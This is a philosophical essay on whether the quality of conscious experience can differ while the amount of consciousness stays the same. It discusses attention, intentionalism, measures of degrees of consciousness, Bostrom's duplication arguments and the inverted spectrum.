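# Can the quality of experience vary while the amount of consciousness stays fixed?

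## What the question asks

A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. People who study consciousness ask both how much of it a being has and what the being's experience is like. The question here is whether two minds, or one mind at two times, could be equally conscious and yet have experience in very different ways. Suppose two equally wakeful people hear the same piano chord. One hears a single fused sound, while the other hears separate notes sounding together. Their experiences differ, but the difference gives no obvious reason to call either listener more conscious.

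Listeners do vary in this way. In *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* (2020), McPherson, Dolan and colleagues played pairs of simultaneous notes to non-musicians in Boston and to the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon with little exposure to Western music. After each pair, listeners said whether they had heard one sound or two. Both groups reported one sound more often when the two frequencies formed a simple ratio, as in an octave (2 to 1) or a fifth (3 to 2), where the combined overtones resemble those of a single note. The Tsimane' reported one sound more often than the Bostonians did, although they could reliably tell one talker from two. The experiment did not measure consciousness, so the example of the two listeners at the piano only assumes that they are equally conscious.

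Fusion is also harder to define than it sounds. The psychologist Carl Stumpf, who traced musical consonance to fusion, began by counting how often people mistook two tones for one. According to *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, he later decided that fusion was the forming of a coherent whole whose notes a sophisticated listener can still pick out at will. A listener who cannot tell the notes apart arguably hears fewer things, while one who hears them as a whole but could pick them out seems to hear the same things differently. Much of what follows depends on distinguishing these two cases.

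### The terms

In this report, "consciousness" always means phenomenal consciousness, which someone has if there is some way it feels to be them. The philosopher Andrew Lee, in *The Light & the Room*, distinguishes this from wakefulness, responsiveness and self-awareness. For example, a dreamer is not awake and a paralysed person may not respond, but both may still be conscious in this sense.

The quality of an experience is what the experience is like as a whole. The amount of consciousness is how much consciousness there is, on whichever measure is under discussion. Whether such a quantity exists is disputed. Lee argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and that most theories imply the quantity exists.

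The remaining terms describe the system that has the experience. Its architecture is its lasting organisation: its parts, their connections and how they affect one another. The same sound reaches both listeners at the piano, so the difference in their experience must come from the listeners, though not necessarily from their architecture. Years of ear training may have permanently changed one listener's brain, or she may just be listening for the middle note this evening.

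Integration is the degree to which a system works as one whole that does not divide without loss. It is easy to confuse with the unity of an experience. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch illustrate this unity in *Consciousness* (2015) with the word HONEYMOON on a blank page. Seeing that word differs from seeing HONEY on the left and, separately, MOON on the right. Integrated information theory, which Tononi devised, links integration to unity and derives both the amount of consciousness and the quality of experience from one structure of causes and effects. These are substantive claims, which the definitions neither imply nor rule out.

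Filtering is any process that selects, blocks or reshapes what enters experience. Following one voice at a loud party involves filtering. The human eye's insensitivity to most ultraviolet light is a more permanent example.

### What is experienced and how it is given

The quality of an experience consists of what is experienced, such as notes, colours or a pain in the knee, and how it is experienced, which can differ while the things experienced stay the same. Lee and Fink, in *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, mention some likely examples of the second part, including the apparent flow of time and the way vision becomes less precise from the centre of the visual field to its edge.

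One way to distinguish what appears in an experience from how the experience is given is to list everything that appears to the subject, with its properties, place and relations. If two experiences yield the same list but still differ for the subject, the difference lies in how experience is given. But anyone can explain away such a difference by adding an item to one list, such as "the middle note seemed prominent", so we need a rule for what can go on it. Speaks (2010) offers a usable one in *Attention and Intentionalism*, where he holds that perception can in principle be wrong about any property it represents. For example, a white wall can look red. An item therefore goes on the list only if the experience could be mistaken about it.

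Attention passes this test most clearly. Speaks describes a horizontal line crossed by several vertical ones on a white sheet. The viewer attends to one crossing and then, without moving the eyes, to the next. Nothing in the figure seems to move or change colour, and the figure can be small enough to fit inside the region where vision is sharpest, so the shift brings no extra detail. Still, no one would confuse the two experiences. A listener who shifts from one voice of a duet to the other can notice the same kind of change. It is hard to see how the viewer's experience could be wrong about which crossing was prominent, since that would take an experience of attending to the left crossing while not attending to it.

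The philosopher Sebastian Watzl has built a theory on this kind of case. According to Chaturvedi's *Attentional structuring, subjectivity, and the ubiquity of reflexive inner awareness*, Watzl takes attention to be the activity of structuring experience into a centre and a periphery. On this view, hearing a voice in focus while a page sits at the edge of awareness has a character beyond that of the hearing and the seeing taken separately. Watzl also makes the much stronger claim that a mental state is conscious only if it has a place in such a structure. The distinction between what is experienced and how it is given can stand without that claim.

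Blur is a less clear case, because sharp and blurred sight of the same page probably differ in both what is experienced and how. A reader who takes off her glasses does not conclude that the ink has run, which suggests that blur is not a property of the page. But what she experiences does change. David Bourget argues in *Representationalism, perceptual distortion and the limits of phenomenal concepts* (2020) that distorted experiences always have poorer content than normal ones. This is plainly right for severe blur, where she can no longer make out the words, and it would be odd if mild blur removed nothing but slightly worse blur did. However, things seen from the corner of the eye also lack detail and do not look blurred in the same way, so loss of detail may not be all there is to blur.

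How to treat felt time depends on the case. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen first sets aside mere belief, since someone in pain for six minutes who thinks it lasted five has still had six minutes of pain. He then cites a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour, and who felt that the few seconds before the car stopped lasted five minutes. If the stop really looked that long, the experience misrepresented its duration, and duration belongs on the list. On another explanation Mogensen discusses, though, what changes in an emergency is the pace of thought, and outside events feel slow by comparison. That would fit a free-fall experiment he cites, which found that frightened people did not see rapid changes in any finer detail. Even so, a defender of the list could count the relation between events and thoughts as one more thing experienced.

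A better example would be two minds whose normal pace differs. Mogensen considers hummingbirds and digital emulations of human brains on fast hardware, which might experience more in a minute than people do. Time would seem to each of them to pass at a normal pace, and each could be right about how long a minute is. No one knows whether any two real minds differ in this way.

The example of the fragmented scene needs someone who experiences the same things in a looser arrangement. Damage to the parietal lobes on both sides of the brain can cause Bálint's syndrome, in which a patient recognises single objects but sees no scene around them. Rafal (2024), in *Seeing without a Scene*, describes a man who, shown a comb and a spoon one in front of the other, reported the comb or the spoon but never both. A woman with the syndrome steered for her bedroom by a large lamp and fell over the dining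 table. These patients lose some of what they would otherwise see, as the woman did with the table, and some also make outright errors, such as giving one letter the colour of another. Ventral simultanagnosia comes closer to the example. *Visual Perception and Fixation Patterns in an Individual with Ventral Simultanagnosia* reports that patients with this condition can see several objects at once but process them one after another. Even these patients may miss some relations between the objects.

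Of the four examples, only attention neatly separates the two parts of quality. In the other three, a change in how experience is given tends to change what is experienced, so anyone comparing two real minds has to check for that.

### The objection that it is all content

Many philosophers accept intentionalism, the view that two perceptual experiences cannot differ in what they are like without differing in content, that is, in how they present things as being. *Arguments for intentionalism* (Speaks 2009) sets out an argument for this view by Alex Byrne. Suppose a subject with a perfect memory has two experiences in a row that differ in what they are like. She will notice the difference. When someone asks her about her experience of a red wall, she attends to the colour the wall seems to have, because she has nothing else to go on. Noticing a change in her experience therefore means noticing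 a change in how things seem, which is a change in content. Gilbert Harman illustrated the observation behind this argument with the example of Eloise, who is looking at a tree. She experiences every colour as a feature of the tree or its surroundings, and when she tries to turn her attention to the experience itself, she finds only more features of the tree.

The objection has worked well in the past. A coin seen at an angle looks round but also, in some sense, elliptical, and content once seemed unable to capture how this differs from seeing the coin face-on. The intentionalist answers that the coin appears tilted in one case and not in the other, and an experience can be right or wrong about whether a coin is tilted.

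Attention is harder for the intentionalist to explain. The natural reply is that the viewer represents one crossing as prominent, but Speaks has other objections to it besides the rule about error. For a crossing to be prominent just is for the viewer to attend to it, so the reply only relabels as content the feature that needs explaining. It also weakens the case for intentionalism. If Eloise's experience represented her own attending, she should find that too when she looks inward, and Harman's point was that she finds only the tree. Speaks defends a restricted intentionalism by treating attention as having its own feel, separate from vision, much as a toothache can accompany an unchanged view. This changes little here, because quality covers the whole experience, including the feel of attention.

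Byrne's argument also starts from consecutive experiences of a single subject. Byrne tries to extend it to pairs of people, but Speaks points out that when the experiences belong to two subjects, no one can introspect both, and it becomes unclear what a noticeable difference would be. The comparison of architectures is also a comparison between different subjects.

Even if the intentionalist is right, and every difference in sharpness, focus or unity is a difference in some special kind of content, we can still ask whether minds that differ in that content throughout could be equally conscious. But these differences would then be less clearly distinct from a difference in colour.

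### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that at least two experiences differ in quality but involve the same amount of consciousness. This looks trivial. When someone sees a red wall and then a blue one, the quality of her experience changes, but nobody supposes that she has become more or less conscious. Whether the amounts are exactly equal depends on how consciousness is measured. Under integrated information theory, the amounts would have to be calculated and might turn out slightly unequal. But it would be surprising if no two experiences of different quality involved the same amount.

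The strong claim is that two architectures can differ in how experience is given, across everything the two systems experience, and still have equal amounts of consciousness. This is not trivial, because people tend to treat the features concerned as signs of more or less consciousness. For example, the fragmented vision of the woman who fell over the table does not settle whether she is less conscious than her neighbours or just as conscious, but in pieces. Lee warns against inferring that consciousness comes in degrees because intensity, vivacity and complexity do. Trees vary in height and number of leaves, but one is not more of a tree than another. This blocks the inference from "less unified" to "less conscious", but it is not a positive reason to think the amounts are equal.

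The coloured walls differ in another way, since the viewer's architecture stays the same whether she sees red or blue. A change large enough to alter the unity or focus of all her experience would change her organisation, and on many theories a system's organisation is what makes it conscious. The same change could easily affect both the quality of her experience and the amount of her consciousness.

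Quality and amount can each be the same or different, which gives four combinations:

| | Same amount | Different amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Same quality** | One person has exactly the same experience twice | Two beings feel exactly alike, yet one is more conscious |
| **Different quality** | A red wall, then a blue one | Wide awake, then nearly asleep (on most measures) |

*The Negative Semantic Argument* defends the view that consciousness is all or nothing. On that view, all conscious beings have the same amount of consciousness. If consciousness instead comes in degrees, quality and amount are fully independent only if each can change while the other stays fixed.

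Lee gives a reason to doubt that the amount of consciousness can change while its quality stays fixed. He uses "subjectivity" for whatever makes a being feel some way at all, as opposed to the particular way it feels, and he thinks degrees of consciousness are most naturally understood as degrees of subjectivity. But subjectivity is itself an aspect of what it is like to be that being. He compares it with hue. Two paints of the same hue can differ in colour because one is paler, but paints of different hues always differ in colour. Likewise, two beings with the same degree of subjectivity could differ in the quality of their experience, but any difference in subjectivity would also be a difference in quality.

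If that is right, quality and amount are not fully independent. The weak and strong claims are unaffected, since both require only that quality can vary while amount stays fixed. A critic could refute the strong claim only by showing that changing how experience is given throughout a system always changes how much consciousness there is.

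## What "amount of consciousness" could mean

If someone argues that changing how experience is given must also change the amount of consciousness, they need a way to measure that amount. The main candidates are the degree of subjectivity, the level of wakeful awareness, the intensity of experience, the richness of its content, and the number of experiences. Integrated information theory adds a calculated quantity, Φ. Two minds can be equal on one of these measures and differ greatly on another, so calling them "equally conscious" means little unless we specify the measure.

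In *Does sentience come in degrees?*, an early commentary on insect minds, Lee (2020) separates the question of whether one being can be more conscious than another from two questions that people often confuse with it. The first is whether the amounts vary smoothly. A lamp with ten brightness settings can give more or less light, but only in steps. The second is whether some beings are borderline cases of being conscious. Lee later used the example of mass, which comes in degrees although nothing is a borderline case of having mass. So someone who thinks that consciousness is always definitely present or definitely absent can still hold that some beings have more of it.

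### The light and the room

People often describe being conscious as having the lights on inside. Lee thinks this is a good metaphor with two readings, because consciousness could be the light or the whole lit room. The light stands for subjectivity, and the room for phenomenal character, the way it feels to be a particular being. The two always occur together, because the lights are on exactly when the room is lit, but they differ. Any change in the lighting changes the room, but rooms with identical lighting can have different furniture. Colour depends on hue in the same way.

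Lee takes degrees of consciousness to be degrees of subjectivity because subjectivity, unlike the way an experience feels, seems to be something a being could have more of. We can easily wonder whether some creatures have more subjectivity than others, but it is harder to say what it would mean for the way it feels to be a dog to be greater than the way it feels to be a cat. Subjectivity is also the hardest of the measures to apply, because on Lee's analysis one being is more conscious than another if it has more of whatever consciousness is, and nobody yet knows what that is.

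Quality can certainly vary while subjectivity stays fixed, because the contents of a being's experience can change without changing what makes it feel some way at all. The strong claim also covers minds that differ throughout in unity or focus. Whether two such minds can have the same subjectivity depends on whether unity and focus are themselves part of subjectivity. If Watzl is right that every conscious state needs a place in a structure of centre and periphery, that structure looks like part of what makes a being feel some way at all, and a mind that organised its attention differently might also differ in subjectivity.

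However, a light can change without becoming brighter or dimmer overall. Lee imagines one that varies in both intensity and aperture, so it could give a bright, narrow beam or a dim, wide one. An engineer could measure a real lamp's total output and find that it is the same for both beams, but nobody knows how to measure a total for subjectivity.

### Wakefulness, intensity and richness

In a hospital, "level of consciousness" usually means wakeful awareness, or how far someone is from deep sleep or anaesthesia and how readily they take in and respond to their surroundings. Wakefulness comes in degrees, but it is a poor guide to how much experience someone is having. A person dreaming vividly of a house fire ranks lower on this scale than a drowsy train passenger gazing at the seat in front, but the dreamer may well be having the fuller experience.

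Two people can be equally alert but experience things differently, as when one lifeguard takes in the whole beach and another follows a single swimmer. Large changes in alertness give less support to the strong claim, because they also change the quality of experience. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) describes how a person losing consciousness might pass through states in which awareness becomes more fragmented, and the fragments become briefer, scarcer and more diffuse until nothing remains. At some point the person may have less consciousness, or just a sparser kind of experience, and we can't tell which from the description alone.

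Intensity is how strong an experience is, such as how much a burn hurts or how loud a noise sounds. It is part of an experience's quality, since a strong pain feels different from a weak one, but the rest of the quality can vary while intensity stays the same. For example, a burn and a cramp might hurt equally but feel different. Less similar experiences are harder to compare, and it is unclear what would make the smell of coffee exactly as intense as a toothache. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value*, a research agenda on which minds matter morally and how much, asks whether "felt intensity" refers to a single dimension even among pleasant and unpleasant experiences.

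A weak experience is also hard to tell apart from an experience of something weak. Lopez (2024), in *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness*, discusses this problem in connection with the attentional blink. Participants in these experiments watch a rapid series of items that includes two targets, then rate how clearly they saw the second. Processing the first target uses up attention, so less is available for the second when it follows soon afterwards.

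In some early studies with a 21-point scale, most ratings fell near the two ends, as if people either saw the target or did not. More recent studies, including one by Eiserbeck and colleagues in 2022, used a four-point scale from "not seen" to "clearly seen". Participants used the whole scale, and they gave high ratings more often as the gap between targets grew. These ratings could reflect degrees of consciousness, but they don't establish that consciousness comes in degrees. Someone who reports a slight impression of a face might be having a faint experience of the face or a full experience of a faint-looking face. Both would get the same rating, but only the faint experience would be a lesser degree of consciousness.

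Richness of content is how much an experience contains at once, counting both the number of things and the detail in which they appear. Suppose two women have the same hearing, touch, thoughts and feelings, but one can see and the other was born blind. The sighted woman's experience contains everything the other's does and much more. If richness measures the amount of consciousness, the blind woman might seem to be less conscious.

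Few people would accept this conclusion once they saw that it also implies that the sighted woman becomes much less conscious whenever she closes her eyes to listen to music, and that birds that see ultraviolet light are, other things being equal, more conscious than people. On the other measures, the blind woman has no less consciousness than her friend. She is as awake, her toothaches hurt as much, and she too has a single stream of experience. Nothing suggests that she has less of what makes a being feel some way at all. It is more accurate to say that she is not conscious *of* colours, which leaves open whether she is less conscious. In real cases, a blind person may also notice sounds and textures that a sighted person misses, so either could have the higher total.

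Lee argues against using the size of the room as a measure of consciousness. A dark room still has a size, so by this measure a being with no experience would have a positive amount of consciousness. Defenders of richness can avoid this by counting only what is lit, so a dark room scores zero. They would still have to explain why adding furniture to a lit room should count as adding light.

Richness can stay fixed while quality varies, and at least sometimes while the way experience is given varies. For example, a viewer who shifts her attention from one crossing of lines in a figure to another sees no more lines than before. But richness is unlikely to stay fixed when vision breaks up as it does in Bálint's syndrome, because those patients fail to see much of what is in front of them.

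### Several dimensions or one scale

In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen challenged the practice of ranking global states by how conscious they are. Global states, such as wakefulness, dreaming and sedation, affect a person's whole experience. As Lopez explains, Bayne and his colleagues hold that these states vary along several dimensions. One is how deeply the brain has processed what reaches consciousness. A person may hear speech or only a string of sounds, and see objects or only edges and textures. Another is how widely a conscious state can guide thought and action.

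These dimensions can vary independently. A dreamer may see people and hear them speak, but can do very little about it. Someone just waking from an anaesthetic might be able to squeeze a hand but hear the nurse's words only as noise. A single scale would have to rank one of these states above the other, or rank them equally, and would lose the information about how they differ. In Hohwy and Koroma's interview *On different ways of being conscious*, Hohwy concludes that global states are "modes", or different ways of being conscious, and do not come in degrees or levels.

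If he is right, global states differ in quality without differing in degree, but only because consciousness doesn't come in degrees. This supports the strong claim less than it might seem to, because it would show that neither of two minds is more conscious than the other, but not that they have equal amounts of consciousness.

Bayne and his co-authors also argue more directly that degrees of consciousness make no sense. To be conscious, they say, is to have a subjective point of view, and a being cannot have a point of view to a greater or lesser extent. Lopez answers with a parallel argument that consciousness does come in degrees, because it requires attention and attention comes in degrees. The two arguments have the same form and cannot both be sound. The form is weak, because a thing need not come in degrees just because something it requires does. For example, winning an election requires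 votes, and a candidate can have more or fewer of them, but being elected does not come in degrees.

Lee replies to the argument from dimensions that many properties have several dimensions and still come in degrees. Health, for example, depends on the condition of the heart, lungs and joints, but we can still say that an Olympic rower is healthier than someone in intensive care. Size, velocity and athleticism are similar. He also suspects that some sceptics are confusing subjectivity with phenomenal character. Phenomenal character has a huge number of dimensions, since every patch of the visual field can change colour independently, but it does not follow that subjectivity has more than one.

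This reply shows that having many dimensions does not rule out degrees, but it does not provide a scale. Lee has become more optimistic about finding one. In 2020 he recommended talking directly about intensity, complexity and the like, and avoiding "degrees of sentience" until someone had worked out what the phrase meant. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), he argued that the most prominent objections to the notion fail.

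Lopez goes further, proposing that more attention typically brings more consciousness. She notes that attention affects how sharp and intense people's perceptions are, and plausibly also how unified their experience is and how aware they are of themselves. She argues that the more dimensions attention affects, the more likely it is that consciousness itself varies with attention. This would threaten the strong claim, because focus and unity are central examples of how experience is given. However, she acknowledges that an opponent can accept these correlations and insist that only features of consciousness vary, while consciousness itself is either present or absent. Her view also allows the amount of consciousness to stay fixed. If a mind has a fixed supply of attention, as some of the psychologists she cites suppose, widening its focus spreads that supply more thinly. The total could stay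 the same while the division into focus and background changed completely.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "conscious". Sceptics say that in its phenomenal sense it can't be modified by "more" or "slightly", just as "prime" can't when applied to numbers. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that it is sometimes a minimal-standard gradable adjective, like "bent". One rod can be more bent than another, but any rod with the slightest bend is bent. "Tall" works differently, since someone can have some height without being tall.

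If "conscious" is like "bent", a being with the faintest experience is conscious, but others could be more conscious, just as a slightly bent rod is bent although other rods are more bent. This would explain why the sceptics find degrees of consciousness so odd. The fact that even the faintest experience makes a being conscious can seem to imply that nothing could be more conscious. The comparison with "bent" makes it meaningful to ask who is more conscious, but it does not show that any two beings differ, since "bent" would still be a gradable word if every rod had the same bend.

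### Why exact equality is demanding

Degrees of health can still be hard to compare because health has many dimensions. The rower is healthier than the patient in intensive care, but it may be impossible to say whether someone with asthma is healthier than someone with a bad knee. According to Lopez, Lee accepts this kind of gap for consciousness. Consciousness comes in degrees if some pairs of states are comparable, even if others are not.

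That is enough to make sense of "more conscious", but the strong claim also needs a sense of "exactly as conscious". The most cautious way to combine several dimensions is to rank one state above another only if it scores at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. Then two states are equal only if they score the same on every dimension. If unity is one of the dimensions, two minds that differ in unity can never be equal. Either one outranks the other or they are incomparable, so the rule alone makes the strong claim false for those two minds.

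A less cautious rule would let a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. The crow family provides a possible example. Lopez reports an argument by Jonathan Birch and colleagues that these birds see in richer detail than people do, being more sensitive to motion and to a wider range of light. But the two halves of their brains process information separately, so their experience may be less unified. Here are some invented scores out of ten, with the totals that result from giving richness 40, 50 or 60 per cent of the weight and unity the rest:

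| | Richness | Unity | Richness 40% | Richness 50% | Richness 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crow** | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| **Crow with slightly better sight** | 8.1 | 4 | 5.64 | 6.05 | 6.46 |
| **Person** | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

The crow and the person are equally conscious only if richness and unity have exactly the same weight. Anyone who says they are equal therefore needs a reason to think that a point of richness is worth exactly a point of unity, and it is hard to see what that reason could be.

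The same difficulty arises without numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a test that Ruth Chang named the Small Improvement Argument. In an example from Joseph Raz, someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, which also seems wrong. So the original careers were not equally good either.

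Now suppose that neither the crow nor the person seems more conscious, and that the crow's sight then improves very slightly, so that it sees one more shade of violet, as in the middle row of the table. The improved crow has a little more richness than the original and no less unity, so it is more conscious than the original if these dimensions measure consciousness. If the original crow was exactly as conscious as the person, the improved crow must be more conscious than the person. But if it was unclear how to weigh sight against unity before, such a small improvement should not settle the comparison. And if the improved crow is not more conscious than the person, the original crow and the person were not equally conscious.

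Some philosophers resist this kind of argument. They may say that there is a correct weighting, so either one of the two is more conscious or they are equally conscious, and we do not know which. Others attribute the problem to vagueness. "More conscious" might be too imprecise to settle the comparison, just as "bald" is too imprecise to settle whether some men are bald. In that case it is indeterminate whether the crow is more conscious than the person, less conscious, or equally conscious.

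Chang thinks that such things are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in such different fields that neither was more creative, and it would be a mistake to call them equally creative. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each a little worse than the last, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. One small step in a single respect should not turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series. The same reasoning applies to a series of crows with gradually worse eyesight, as long as the last one is clearly less conscious than the person.

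The test is less convincing when applied to crows than to careers, because people have some experience of choosing careers and none of comparing amounts of consciousness across species. Our sense that the extra shade of violet doesn't settle which mind is more conscious may just reflect ignorance. The test still shows that failing to find either mind more conscious is not evidence that they are equal. They could also be on a par, incomparable, or slightly unequal in a way no one can detect. Establishing the strong claim requires a measure that yields a single number and a reason to trust that measure. Without both, we can defend only the weaker conclusion that neither mind is more conscious than the other.

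### Counting experiences

The remaining measure is the number of experiences. It is hard to apply within one mind, because seeing a page while hearing a chord could be two experiences or one experience with two parts. Whole streams of experience, such as the one each person has over a day, are easier to count. If we count streams, quality can vary freely while the amount stays fixed, because two people with one stream each have the same amount of consciousness, however different their streams are.

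Bostrom uses the number of experiences to construct the opposite case, in which quality stays the same and amount changes. He imagines two brains that are identical atom for atom and go through identical processes. On the view he calls Duplication, there are two experiences that feel exactly alike, while on Unification there is only one, with two brains underlying it.

He defends Duplication partly on moral grounds. If Unification were true, making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so we could not object to the copying on that ground. This matters more if the universe is infinite, which he thinks is quite likely, because every possible state of a human brain would then occur somewhere. Unification would then imply that every possible pain already exists regardless of what anyone does, and that torturing someone creates no additional suffering.

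He also argues that Unification would make it unclear how anyone could learn from measurements. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin, while others will misread it as 3.1. If the true figure is 2.7, far more observers will get 2.7, which is why that reading is evidence for it. But under Unification, a billion identical experiences of reading 2.7 count as one, so the correct reading would be no more common among experiences than the mistaken one.

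Strangely, Unification also implies that someone's brain could start producing experience at 10:32 tonight because it enters a state that has never occurred anywhere else, and stop at 10:34 because it enters a state that has already occurred elsewhere.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. Zuboff imagined two identical brains on an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching parts between them, a little at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, you end up on the other side of the table, though at no moment do you cross it. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who you are, and that at every stage there can still be two experiences, one for each brain.

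Bostrom argues against Unification mostly from what it would imply for ethics and science. Its defenders could look for another way to explain why torture is wrong and why measurements are informative, though Bostrom expects any such explanation to be less natural. The moral argument is fairly persuasive even without assuming an infinite universe, because it is hard to believe that a second person's agony adds nothing just because it is exactly like the first person's.

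If copying a brain creates a second experience, that experience should begin at some point in the process. To find that point, Bostrom assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and he follows one of its copper wires as the machine gradually becomes two. He first imagines a plane running lengthwise through the middle of the wire while it carries a signal, with no current crossing the plane. He then puts a thin sheet of insulation along the plane. Finally, he moves the two halves far apart, adjusting the power so that each resulting computer has the same current and voltage as the original. He does the same for the other wires, the memory and the logic gates.

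An imaginary plane changes nothing, and moving apart two systems that are already independent should not create a mind, so the insulation is the only remaining candidate. Before it is inserted, current could flow around a blockage in the upper half by crossing into the lower half. Afterwards current cannot cross, and the halves would carry out different computations if they received different inputs. The actual signals are the same before and after, so Bostrom concludes that the number of minds depends partly on what the parts of a system *would* do to one another.

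In Bostrom's example, adding the insulation changes the machine's architecture, meaning how its parts can affect each other. This doubles the amount of experience without changing its quality. The strong claim requires a change in architecture that alters the quality and keeps the amount fixed. The two examples are compatible, but Bostrom's is a warning that changing a system's connections can change the number of experiences without affecting what they are like.

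An engineer could also add the insulation gradually, in two ways. One is to insulate one component at a time. A single logic gate is too simple to have an experience, so duplicating one creates no new experience. Once a large enough section of the machine has a separate counterpart for long enough, part of the stream of experience exists twice. Any part that exists twice is fully duplicated, and only the size of the duplicated part varies.

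Alternatively, the engineer might insert very thin, leaky insulation everywhere at once and slowly thicken it. Bostrom models the leak as a random device that lets each signal across with some probability. The two halves might then behave independently by chance, which makes it unclear whether they are running the program once or twice.

He finds the same puzzle in a single computer with unreliable parts. An AND gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1. Suppose each gate is inherently unreliable, giving the right output with a probability of 0.99 even when it is not broken. A run of only 1,000 such operations would be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts. Now suppose a computer built from such parts runs an entire mind program without an error. This run would have produced a full stream of experience if the parts had been perfectly reliable, but none if their outputs had been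 completely random, because it would then have matched the program only by coincidence.

Experience has no natural point between these extremes at which to appear suddenly. It also can't appear piece by piece, because the same unreliability affects every part of the program. Bostrom suggests that the quantity of experience instead varies smoothly, so a machine might produce 0.85 of a stream of experience, with exactly the same quality as a whole one. He considers calling this quantity "intensity" but warns that the word would mislead, because a fractional pain feels just like a whole one, unlike a less intense pain. He later uses the idea to question a well-known argument about replacing neurons with silicon chips.

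It is hard to understand what 0.85 of an experience could be. If a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3 and feels exactly the same, in what sense is there less of it? Bostrom answers that there is less pain in the same sense as when one person, rather than two, has a certain pain. This explains the fraction in terms of whole numbers, but someone could accept that two brains have two experiences without accepting that one brain can have 0.3 of one.

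A rival explanation is that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable machine runs the program at all. Bostrom responds that fractions could then make our concept of a mind more precise and let us describe such machines exactly. But the machine could instead be a borderline case of consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it’s neither determinately true nor determinately false*, argues that there are states in which experience is neither definitely present nor definitely absent. A half-built house may be a borderline case of a house without being half a house. Similarly, a gradually changing machine might pass through borderline cases of consciousness without ever having a fraction of an experience.

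Bostrom's cases need not conflict with Lee's claim that a difference in subjectivity always makes a difference to phenomenal character. When a brain is duplicated, there is one more experience, but neither copy has more subjectivity than the other. Bostrom treats the unreliable machine in the same way, as having a fraction of an experience rather than a whole experience with less subjectivity. Two beings could therefore feel exactly alike while one contributed more experience to the world, even if Lee is right that neither could be more conscious in his sense.

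### Whether equally intense pains can differ in amount

The Global Priorities Institute asks whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are, and whether this could make one of them worse, but leaves the question open. The answer matters for insects, for example. If an ant and a person had equally intense pains but the ant was much less conscious, someone might want to give the ant's pain less weight.

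Several of the measures give no reason to do so. A burn is just as bad for a person born blind, even though she has no visual experience alongside it, so richness seems irrelevant. Sedation lowers wakefulness and often makes pain easier to bear, but that could be because it weakens the pain itself. If a drowsy patient's pain is as intense as it would be if he were fully awake, it is hard to see why his drowsiness should make it matter less.

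The number of experiences seems to matter. On Bostrom's view, two identical sufferers are worse than one, and the same reasoning implies that 0.3 of a pain is less bad than a whole one, even though the sufferer could never notice the difference.

Degree of subjectivity is the most difficult measure to assess. A simple proposal would multiply the intensity of a pain by the degree to which the sufferer is conscious. If a person and an ant each had a pain of intensity 6, and the person were conscious to degree 1 and the ant to degree 0.5, the person's pain would count as 6 and the ant's as 3. But if Lee is right, this difference in subjectivity is also a difference in what it is like to be the person and the ant, and by assumption it is not a difference in intensity. Nobody has said what else it would be. If the ant's pain just felt fainter, the two pains would not be equally intense, and the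 calculation would have reduced the ant's pain twice for the same difference. The calculation also assumes that subjectivity comes in degrees, but it may be all or nothing.

The Institute also asks whether paying attention to a pain affects how bad it is, other than by changing its intensity. Someone absorbed in a film may have a headache at the edge of her awareness, then turn her attention to it when the film ends. Usually the headache would also start to hurt more. But if it hurt no more than before and was still worse because it was at the centre of her experience, then how an experience is present in someone's awareness would matter morally, apart from its intensity.

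## Swapped colours and replaced neurons

The weak claim has an older and more famous example than the red and blue walls. In 1689 the philosopher John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man the way a marigold looks to another, and vice versa. Both would learn to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and both could sort flowers equally well, so neither would ever find out. Philosophers call this kind of case the inverted spectrum and usually describe it with red and green. Suppose that grass looks to a woman the way ripe tomatoes look to her brother, and tomatoes look to her the way grass looks to him. This gives a short argument for the weak claim:

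1. Two people's experiences of red and green could differ in this way.
2. The difference does not make either person more conscious than the other.
3. So the quality of experience can differ while the amount of consciousness stays the same.

This doesn't quite establish the conclusion, since two minds may fail to be exactly equal even when neither is more conscious. But an exact swap gives an unusually good reason to think the amounts are equal. When the sister looks at a flag that is red on the left and green on the right, her experience is exactly like the one her brother would have if someone hung it the other way round. Nobody thinks rehanging a flag makes the people looking at it more or less conscious.

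### Whether a swap is possible

Philosophers usually describe the swap using a circle of hues. Red, yellow, green and blue each have a shade with no trace of any other hue. The remaining hues look like mixtures, as orange looks both reddish and yellowish. Red sits opposite green, and blue opposite yellow, so half a turn of the circle swaps the colours in each pair. A smaller turn would be easier to detect. If tomatoes looked orange to the sister and pure red to her brother, she would call their colour a mixture and he would not.

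The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* sets out Sydney Shoemaker's argument that such a swap is possible. It starts from Wittgenstein's case of someone who wakes to find that red things look blue and blue things look red. She remarks on how cold the glowing coals look. Over time she learns to call coals red again, though she remembers that they used to look different. Then she loses those memories, and nothing in her use of colour words reveals the change. If a person's colour experience could be inverted from middle age onwards, it is hard to see why it couldn't be inverted from birth.

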